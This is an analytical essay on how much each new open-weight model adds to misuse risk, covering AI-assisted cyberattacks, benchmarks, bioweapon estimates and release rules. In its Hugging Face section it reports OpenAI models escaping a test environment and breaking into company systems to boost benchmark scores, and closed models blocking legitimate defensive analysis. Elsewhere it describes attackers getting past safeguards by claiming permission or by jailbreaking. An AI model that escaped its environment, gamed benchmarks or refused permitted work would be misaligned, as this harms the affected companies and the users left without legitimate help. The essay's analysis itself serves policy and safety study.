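Raz and colleagues did not test an earlier open model, but they designed the prototype to work with any language model. Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 is slightly older than gpt-oss-20b and has better general scores, so it would probably have written the code at least as well. It might have refused more often or less often, which general scores don't measure.

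Running costs made little difference. A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, which Raz and colleagues estimate would cost $0.70 on GPT-5. At DeepSeek v3's hosted price in early 2025, the same run would cost less than three cents. Both amounts are tiny compared with the average ransom of more than $2 million that the paper cites. A cheaper model would matter only to someone attacking huge numbers of people for small amounts.

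### DeepSeek and Chinese hackers

In cases from 2026, models do more of the work of an intrusion. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found a Chinese cybercriminal using DeepSeek with Hermes, an open source agent program. Punto Informatico's *Agente AI con DeepSeek usato per colpire server vulnerabili* reports that the agent chose targets, looked for known weaknesses and tried to exploit two kinds of server, but both attempts failed. The agent did in minutes what would normally take many hours. This is probably the campaign against Asian organisations that Poireault (2026) describes in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*.

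An open model from 2024 might not have managed this many steps without supervision, so the test's result depends on which earlier model was available. By mid-2026 other open models could also run agents, and one of them might have failed just as quickly. Since neither attempt succeeded, DeepSeek added no measurable harm on those servers, although the time saved could matter over many more attempts.

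TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, has evidence of more successful groups. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports the company's finding that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI to do routine tasks and develop malware. One group used DeepSeek to write code that exploits software flaws, and another used it to map a company's internet domains. TeamT5 obtained some of the groups' scripts and logs, but could not always tell which model they had used. The increase may also have other causes, such as new orders from the Chinese government.

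TeamT5's explanation of why Chinese hackers use DeepSeek is the best evidence in these cases that qualities other than benchmark scores affect attackers' choices. Its researchers say the hackers like DeepSeek because it performs well, has few safeguards against hacking, costs little to run and is easy to customise. They had recorded no incident involving Moonshot's more powerful Kimi K3, which they think is too expensive for these groups. That is weak evidence because K3 was new that summer, and the explanation comes from TeamT5 rather than from the hackers.

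It is surprising that skilled groups would care so much about safeguards they could remove, but a group in a hurry might reasonably prefer a model that cooperates from the start. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Peter Garraghan of the security company Mindgard says that every open-weight model has a version without refusals. But a cheap hosting company may not offer that version, and getting around the original's safeguards takes time. Mindgard needed a week to jailbreak Kimi 2.6, even though it described the process as simple.

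If DeepSeek had not existed, these groups could have used Qwen or another Chinese open model. DeepSeek's contribution is the difference in cost, refusals and quality between it and the next best choice. Nobody has measured that difference. It could be substantial for a group that runs models all day, but it is certainly smaller than the total effect of what the groups did with DeepSeek.

### A novice with closed models

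The most successful low-skilled attacker in these reports used closed models. OALABS Research obtained the working files of a young man in Addis Ababa who had broken into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He carelessly edited his CV on the hacked computer he used to launch attacks. OALABS found that he often gave only vague instructions and that Claude did much of the planning and technical work he apparently couldn't do himself.

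Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the man could now easily do the same with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer. This is plausible, but Uren cites no test of it. He does cite an evaluation in which the open Kimi 2.5 was competitive with these two closed models on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. This attacker relied on the model for those skills, so a small gap in ability could matter more to him than to an expert, who can make up for it. He would also have needed a computer that could run Qwen 3.6.

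The safeguards on the closed models barely slowed him down. He claimed to have permission for the work, and in more than 1,000 sessions GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. As long as he could keep using the closed models this way, an open model would have added little for him. If closed providers became better at recognising such customers, an open model of similar ability would matter much more.

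### Closed services as the alternative

Google's reports show that many other attackers use closed models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that in late 2025 attackers were becoming more productive with AI at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. The group's May update describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends a description of the phone's screen to Google's closed Gemini model and follows its directions on what to tap. Gemini has more control over PROMPTSPY than Qwen had over LameHug, so malware of this kind does not depend on open weights. Google disabled assets linked to PROMPTSPY's operators.

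Some Chinese state-linked groups go to considerable trouble to keep using closed models. Google saw one of them combine many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts to share costs, and another try to automate opening premium accounts. They could have downloaded an open model without this effort, so they evidently think the closed models are better or more convenient. The open models of early 2026 were not complete substitutes, at least for these groups.

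OpenAI's and Anthropic's products appear in similar cases. NDTV reports that a Chinese hacking-software company of about ten people consulted ChatGPT while building a tool to decrypt stolen messages. Another group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems. Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News.

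All this reduces what any open model adds for people who can already get what they want from a closed service. The reduction is much smaller for people whom those services have banned, or who fear that the provider will report them.

### Misuse that nobody sees

Published cases are a poor guide to how often criminals use open and closed models. A closed provider can search its own records for misuse, but the developer of an open model has no such records. If 100 criminals used closed models and 100 ran open ones at home, and providers caught 20 of the first group while investigators found two of the second, the public would hear of ten times as many cases involving closed models, although use was equal.

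Investigators mostly learn about other cases through luck or the attackers' mistakes. OALABS had the man's working files, and researchers found the hacking company's work in thousands of screenshots on a public shared drive. LameHug was discovered because its victims received it by email. PromptLock is the only case in the table that definitely ran on the user's own server, and its users were academics. Competent criminals who use open models privately would rarely leave such evidence.

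Closed providers also miss a great deal of misuse, as the ten warnings in more than 1,000 sessions show, so their reports give only a minimum count for their services. Comparing that minimum with the few known cases of local use would make open models look safer than anyone can show they are.

Sometimes investigators can't tell which kind of model a criminal used. Google found criminals preparing to exploit a previously unknown software flaw on a large scale. Google was highly confident from the style of the code that an AI model had helped them find and exploit the flaw, and it did not believe the model was Gemini. This may be the most serious criminal case in Google's report, but the substitution test can't be applied to it without knowing which model the criminals used.

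### Novices, organised criminals and states

Raz and colleagues expect three kinds of attacker to use ransomware like theirs: opportunists working alone or in small groups, criminal organisations, and state-aligned groups. The cases suggest these attackers would value different things in a second open model.

Novices depend most on what the model can do unaided and how easily they can access it. WormGPT's customers paid for a ready-made service, and the man in Addis Ababa needed a model that could fill in the gaps in vague requests. The first open model able to do that on a cheap computer would add a lot for people like him. A second, equally capable model would add much less, unless it ran on hardware they already had or came in a simpler package. Of the attributes Zhang lists, a capable model can make up for a lack of technical skill but not for a lack of money.

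Criminal organisations already have people who can set up a model. Raz and colleagues argue that automation would let them attack smaller victims who had not been worth the staff time. At that scale, reliability, running costs and freedom from account bans begin to matter. An organisation that already runs an adequate open model has that freedom, and would switch to a second one for fewer errors or lower running costs. It would still need a way to get into victims' computers and collect the money.

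TeamT5's findings suggest that state hackers have limited budgets, even though states can pay for almost anything. These groups used AI to get more done with the same skilled staff, so a model that is cheap to run and rarely refuses could increase the number of attacks without making any of them more sophisticated. They can also customise a model, so a good base for fine-tuning is more valuable to them than to a novice. Convenience matters least to state hackers, but they sometimes choose it, as APT28 did when it used a hosted model in LameHug.

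### Hugging Face's investigation

Defenders can also benefit from the qualities that attract attackers to open models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for information that would improve their results on a cybersecurity benchmark. Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, but their safeguards misclassified its analysis as an attack and blocked it, according to CBS News. The company then switched to Z.AI's open GLM-5.2 (Shen, *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026; ChinaTechNews, *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models*, 2026).

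The substitution test should apply to benefits as well as harms. GLM-5.2 was about a month old, and other capable open models, including DeepSeek V4, were already available. If one of those could have done the analysis, GLM-5.2 added no more to this defence than a second equal model adds to an attack. The incident is good evidence that having a capable open model helped Hugging Face, but weaker evidence for the value of GLM-5.2 in particular.

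More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a letter that month that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite was at least as likely. Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one success while defenders have to guard against every possible attack, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage in the short term.

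Closed providers could approve security teams in advance and relax the safeguards for them, which would remove part of the advantage GLM-5.2 had in July. That would help Hugging Face and other well-known companies. A small firm without approval would still have to ask for it during an attack, whereas an open model it had already downloaded would be ready to use.

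## The near-equal open releases of 2026 and the rules that compare them

Hugging Face had several capable open models to choose from in July 2026 because developers were releasing them only weeks apart. The table lists seven releases from 2026. British and American government institutes tested the first three for hacking ability. The last column assumes half a byte per parameter.

| Model | Developer | Weights public | Parameters (billions) | Weights at 4 bits (GB) |
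|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 24 April | 1,600 | 800 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June | 750 | 375 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Due by 27 July | About 2,800 | 1,400 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | About 28 August | 320 | 160 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 15 October | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 4 November | 2,800 | 1,400 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1 December | About 1,000 | About 500 |

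Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives the size of GLM-5.2, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the size of GLM-5.3, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives the size of K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with further training, so the two should be the same size.

None of the six models with a known size comes close to fitting on a 32 GB graphics card. Compression will not help much with K3, because NVIDIA reports that Moonshot already trained it with 4-bit weights, and quality falls quickly below 4 bits. Muse Spark Open is the closest to a desktop model. It runs on two linked Apple Mac Studios, according to Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026).

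Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open models will be concentrated among well-resourced actors. That is probably right for people who want to run a model privately, but less convincing for everyone else, because Moonshot sells access to K3.1 Pro for $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

### Two models that differ mainly at hacking

DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 came out less than eight weeks apart, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives scores for both on the same tests.

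| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 73.6 | 75.3 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 43.8 | 41.7 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 73.5 | 74.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 90.4 | 91.4 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 97.1 | 98.6 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32 (estimated) | 39.3 |

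On the five general tests, the models score within about two points of each other, and V4 Pro scores highest on one. Most people would call them equally capable. The gap is larger on the hacking challenges, and other evidence suggests that it is real.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the two models with closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using two kinds of test. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from work suited to a data analyst to work that calls for ten years of experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

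The second test, The Last Ones, simulated a company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model less than seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

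AISI concluded that both open models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2's results fit that range, but V4 Pro's result on the simulated network would put it further behind. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and they lack the defenders and alarms of a real company.

A developer comparing GLM-5.2 with V4 Pro on general benchmarks would therefore have found almost nothing new, even though GLM-5.2 was clearly better for an attacker who wants an agent to work through a network on its own.

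V4 Pro was still much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An agent resends most of its history at every step, and in May DeepSeek charged only 1.45 cents per million tokens for input it had already processed, according to CAISI. Someone with $46 could pay for one such run with GLM-5.2 or 38 with V4 Pro. The 38 runs are more useful against many poorly protected targets, but of little use if V4 Pro gets stuck at the same early step each time.

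### What a single ability score hides

CAISI combines many tests into one number for each model with a method borrowed from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

*pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)*

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999. This 199-point gap multiplies the odds by about 3.1, so on a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76 per cent of the time.

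By this measure, CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the closed frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the gap had appeared to be about two months. A later developer who used V4 Pro as a baseline and accepted DeepSeek's figures would overestimate what the public already had, and so underestimate what a new model added.

The formula also assumes that two models of equal ability have the same chance of solving any given task. It therefore cannot account for tasks that one model solves and the other fails, where a second model might help an attacker most.

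There is some evidence that two comparable open models can do more together than either can alone. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* tested V4 Pro and the older GLM 5.1 on ten scenarios in which a model had to find and exploit a weakness unaided. The two approached the scenarios differently, and together they matched the closed Opus 4.7. However, the pair had twice as many tokens (10 or 50 million) as each model had alone (5 or 25 million), so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attempts.

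### Safeguards compared with what was already public

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that required developing an exploit step by step. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

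The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* argues that open models are far behind closed ones on safety. It covers an evaluation of GLM-5.2 by the safety organisation SaferAI. The criticism is fair for open models in general, but to judge what GLM-5.2 added, it is better to compare it with open models that people could already download. On the biology questions, GLM-5.2 was the more cautious one. V4 Pro's safeguards were hardly an obstacle either. It occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

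Anyone who runs either model can also remove its refusals, so GLM-5.2's safeguards are no reason to think it added more or less than its abilities suggest.

### Kimi K3 finishes the attack

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. The assessment compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, which had been the best open model at hacking.

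| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Tasks in which the model gained full control of the target program | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and scores how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. K3 scored eight points higher than GLM-5.2 but never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code.

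The average on the simulated network understates what was new. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, and the institutes name only closed models as having done so before. An attacker who gets halfway through a network may gain nothing, while one who finishes may gain everything. If K3's true success rate is 10 per cent, seven attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success:

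*1 − 0.9⁷ = 52 per cent*

One success in ten is very little data, though, and is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

K3 was also much harder to run. It has nearly four times as many parameters as GLM-5.2, and NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* lists only the company's Blackwell processors as supported hardware. A group already running GLM-5.2 on its own servers might have had to buy or rent several times as much memory to get K3's improvement.

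### Smaller, cheaper and sometimes weaker

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company used the time to test the model with vetted security partners, then released it under the MIT licence. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI president Greg Brockman published a warning about open models with hacking skills near the state of the art.

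GLM-5.3 needs less than half the memory of GLM-5.2. That may matter as much as its better scores, because more people can run such a model without a hosting company. With the cache included, it still needs more memory than five 32 GB graphics cards provide, so it suits a small company or a well-funded group better than an individual with a gaming computer. The two-week delay was short compared with the time most organisations take to fix their software.

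Moonshot limited K3.1 Pro in a different way. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the company removed cybersecurity data from the model's training. The released version solves 81 per cent of the problems in a hacking test called xdev-bench-hard, compared with 90.5 per cent for an unrestricted version. These are Moonshot's own figures, and someone with the right data could train the model further to try to restore the ability. Moonshot published how much ability the measure removed, which few developers do. An attacker who finds K3.1 Pro too weak can use GLM-5.3 instead, so the measure prevents harm only if the unrestricted K3.1 Pro would have been better at hacking than GLM-5.3.

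The licence probably does little to keep K3.1 Pro from misusers. A company that earns more than $20 million a year and sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products with over 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Neither condition applies to small hosting companies, which are the least likely to have staff watching for abuse.

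Besides its scores, K3.1 Pro's main additions were a price a third lower than K3's and wider hardware support. TechNode reports that Huawei announced support for the model on its own processors, through versions of the popular inference engines vLLM and SGLang. This could matter to a Chinese organisation that American export controls prevent from buying Nvidia processors, but it makes little difference to someone in Europe who can rent them by the hour.

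Ergo came out four weeks after K3.1 Pro and scored lower on the index that Raschka uses, 323 against 337. He calculates that when their weights came out, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier and Ergo was 175 days behind. By score alone, Ergo added nothing to what people could already download. But it takes up about a third as much memory as K3.1 Pro, and a company that avoids Chinese models might adopt it. The score also doesn't measure hacking ability, which Moonshot had deliberately limited in K3.1 Pro.

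Being the best open model doesn't guarantee many users. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, had a tenth as many downloads after a month as DeepSeek R1 and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss.

### Rules that refer to existing models

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing the safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The rule compares capability and safeguards but does not mention licences, size or supporting software. To judge the overall risk honestly, OpenAI would have to consider at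 least size and supporting software.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 includes a criterion for whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome. A second model of equal ability is very unlikely to meet this criterion, since the first already enables the same outcomes. That could change if "uniquely" referred to what a particular attacker can run. A laptop-sized model might be the only one that someone without a server can run, even if a much larger model with the same abilities is public.

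The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to taking such differences into account. It reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the developer must find that the model has no materially different risk scenarios, scores at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and has no known differences in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards or affordances that would foreseeably increase the risk. Affordances include the tools a model can use and the way its developer distributes it, so a small version or support in Ollama could count. The list does not name licences.

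The Code also requires the developer to know the reference model well. Developers know their own earlier models well enough, but rarely a rival's, because even open releases normally omit details of their training data. A company therefore could not easily justify a new release by citing another developer's model.

Tse and colleagues propose judging an open release on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society can cope. The first criterion includes the infrastructure a model depends on, so the assessment takes size into account. They also argue that an open model should trigger closer examination at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because the developer cannot correct a mistake after release. Z.ai staff helped write the document, so the company's next releases will show how seriously it takes the proposal.

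In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, studied open models with at least 10 billion parameters, the limit set by a presidential order. *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, its report, says that newer models below the limit might match older ones above it. A size limit like this can be backwards, because it covers the models that few people can run and exempts those that fit on a laptop, such as DeepSeek's eight-billion-parameter version of R1.

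NTIA recommended monitoring instead of restrictions. One of its proposed warning signs was the ability of the best closed models, since open models were likely to match them within months or years. Companies and organisations that commented estimated the delay at about six months to a year and a half. AISI later measured delays of four to ten months for hacking, which are in the lower part of that range or below it.

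### How small additions accumulate

Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of some dangerous ability, and a rule permits any release that scores no more than 3 points above the best model already public. Ten developers then release models in turn, each scoring 2 points higher than the last. The rule permits every release, and the best open model ends up scoring 60.

OpenAI's researchers warned of this in their study of gpt-oss, though they relied on a comparison with the latest rivals. The simplest remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. If the rule permitted at most 10 points above the original 40, the fifth release would reach the limit and the sixth would exceed it. A developer could report both how much the new model adds beyond the latest rival and how much open models have improved since a chosen date.

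Real steps are not always as small as the two-point steps in the example. K3 came about six weeks after GLM-5.2 and scored eight points higher on ExploitBench. But a two-point step would be hard to detect, because two official ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 differ by more than that. CAISI's July assessment gave the model 21.4, and the later joint assessment with AISI gave it 24.

A small step can also have a large effect on long tasks. *The capability gap* gives the example of a model that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time and completes five steps in a row 59 per cent of the time. With 80 per cent, it completes them only 33 per cent of the time. On a 32-step attack where any failure ends the attempt, raising the success rate per step from 95 to 97 per cent nearly doubles the chance of finishing:

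*0.95³² = 19 per cent; 0.97³² = 38 per cent*

Real agents can retry a failed step, which weakens the effect. Still, a limit of 2 or 3 points on a single-step test could allow a big change in what an unattended agent can do.

A fixed baseline also has problems. Somebody has to choose the date, and tests become less able to distinguish models as scores approach the maximum. Most seriously, a developer who stays within the limit may achieve very little. If Moonshot had withheld K3.1 Pro, the best open score on Raschka's index in early December would still have been at least 323 instead of 337, because Amazon published Ergo. The fifth developer in the example could stop at the limit, and the sixth could still exceed it.

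This objection is a strong reason not to expect one company's restraint to stop the series, but restraint still has value. A few months' delay gives defenders time to use the closed models they already have to find and fix weaknesses, and AISI describes the lag as a period for this work. The objection also assumes that the other developers won't change their behaviour. A limit that applied to all of them would remove the problem, and Tse and colleagues cite a United Nations scientific panel that considers shared thresholds urgent. But Mozilla reports in its September edition that Washington debated a ban on open weights over the summer and decided against it.

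### Biological weapons and the second model

Small steps that add up are most worrying where one success could kill a great many people. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a central estimate that releasing open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only well-guarded closed models had this ability.

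The average comes mainly from a small chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt estimated that COVID-19 killed around 30 million people and thought such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would give 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 from pandemics of that size alone would take about 0.33 points, so the estimate depends heavily on how far the increase exceeds 0.1 points and on the chance of a deadlier pandemic. He called the estimate very uncertain, mostly because nobody knows how many reasonably competent people want to attempt such an attack.

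Greenblatt nevertheless thought that the benefits of releasing these models probably outweighed the deaths. Researchers outside the big companies could study and alter the models, and the public would see what AI can do. Both might reduce the risk that much more powerful systems escape human control. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. Reducing those expected deaths by one part in 16,000 would be enough to prevent 100,000 deaths.

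The conclusion depends heavily on the estimated risk of takeover. Someone who thinks the risk is a hundred times smaller would need open models to reduce it by one part in 160 to offset each year of such deaths, which is a lot to expect from outside research and public awareness. Greenblatt did not campaign for these releases, but he advised people worried about takeover not to campaign against them either. He thought open weights would probably be harmful once models could significantly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help, but he was unsure whether campaigning against such releases would be wise even then.

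His figures compare a world with such open models to a world without any, so they don't apply directly to each new release. If one model already gives amateurs this help, a second, equally capable one adds deaths only by reaching new people or helping amateurs avoid more mistakes. If the second model were easier to run and raised expected deaths by 5 per cent (an invented figure), it would still add 5,000 deaths a year.

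The benefits shrink too, and perhaps faster. Safety researchers who can already study one capable open model learn less from a second, and the first has already shown the public what such models can do. Greenblatt's case for accepting the first release is therefore a poor argument for the second, unless the second offers researchers something new. His preferred precautions would reduce the risk from both. He suggested that removing dangerous virology from the training data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and that proper screening of synthetic DNA orders could remove most of the risk from models at this level of ability.

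Scott Alexander is also unwilling to campaign against open weights, for a different reason. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times as effective. Most past attacks by private groups killed nobody, so he expects a small AI-assisted attack to frighten governments into action before a large one is possible. He accepts that a small attack might not happen in time, because attacks are so rare and AI is progressing so fast.

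His argument relies on each release being a small step beyond the last, which is also why every release can pass a test against the one before it. He does not address the problem that a ban after the first small attack would stop new releases but leave all the earlier models on people's disks. If one of those models could already do more than the first attacker managed, that attack would come too late to serve as a warning.

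After an AI-enabled terrorist attack, investigators would need to know which model the attacker had used and why, because identifying the model would not be enough to establish what its release had added. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, Harvard's Belfer Center, October 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack, and makes nine falsifiable predictions about it. Including distributors is sensible, because the copy an attacker downloads may come from someone other than the developer.
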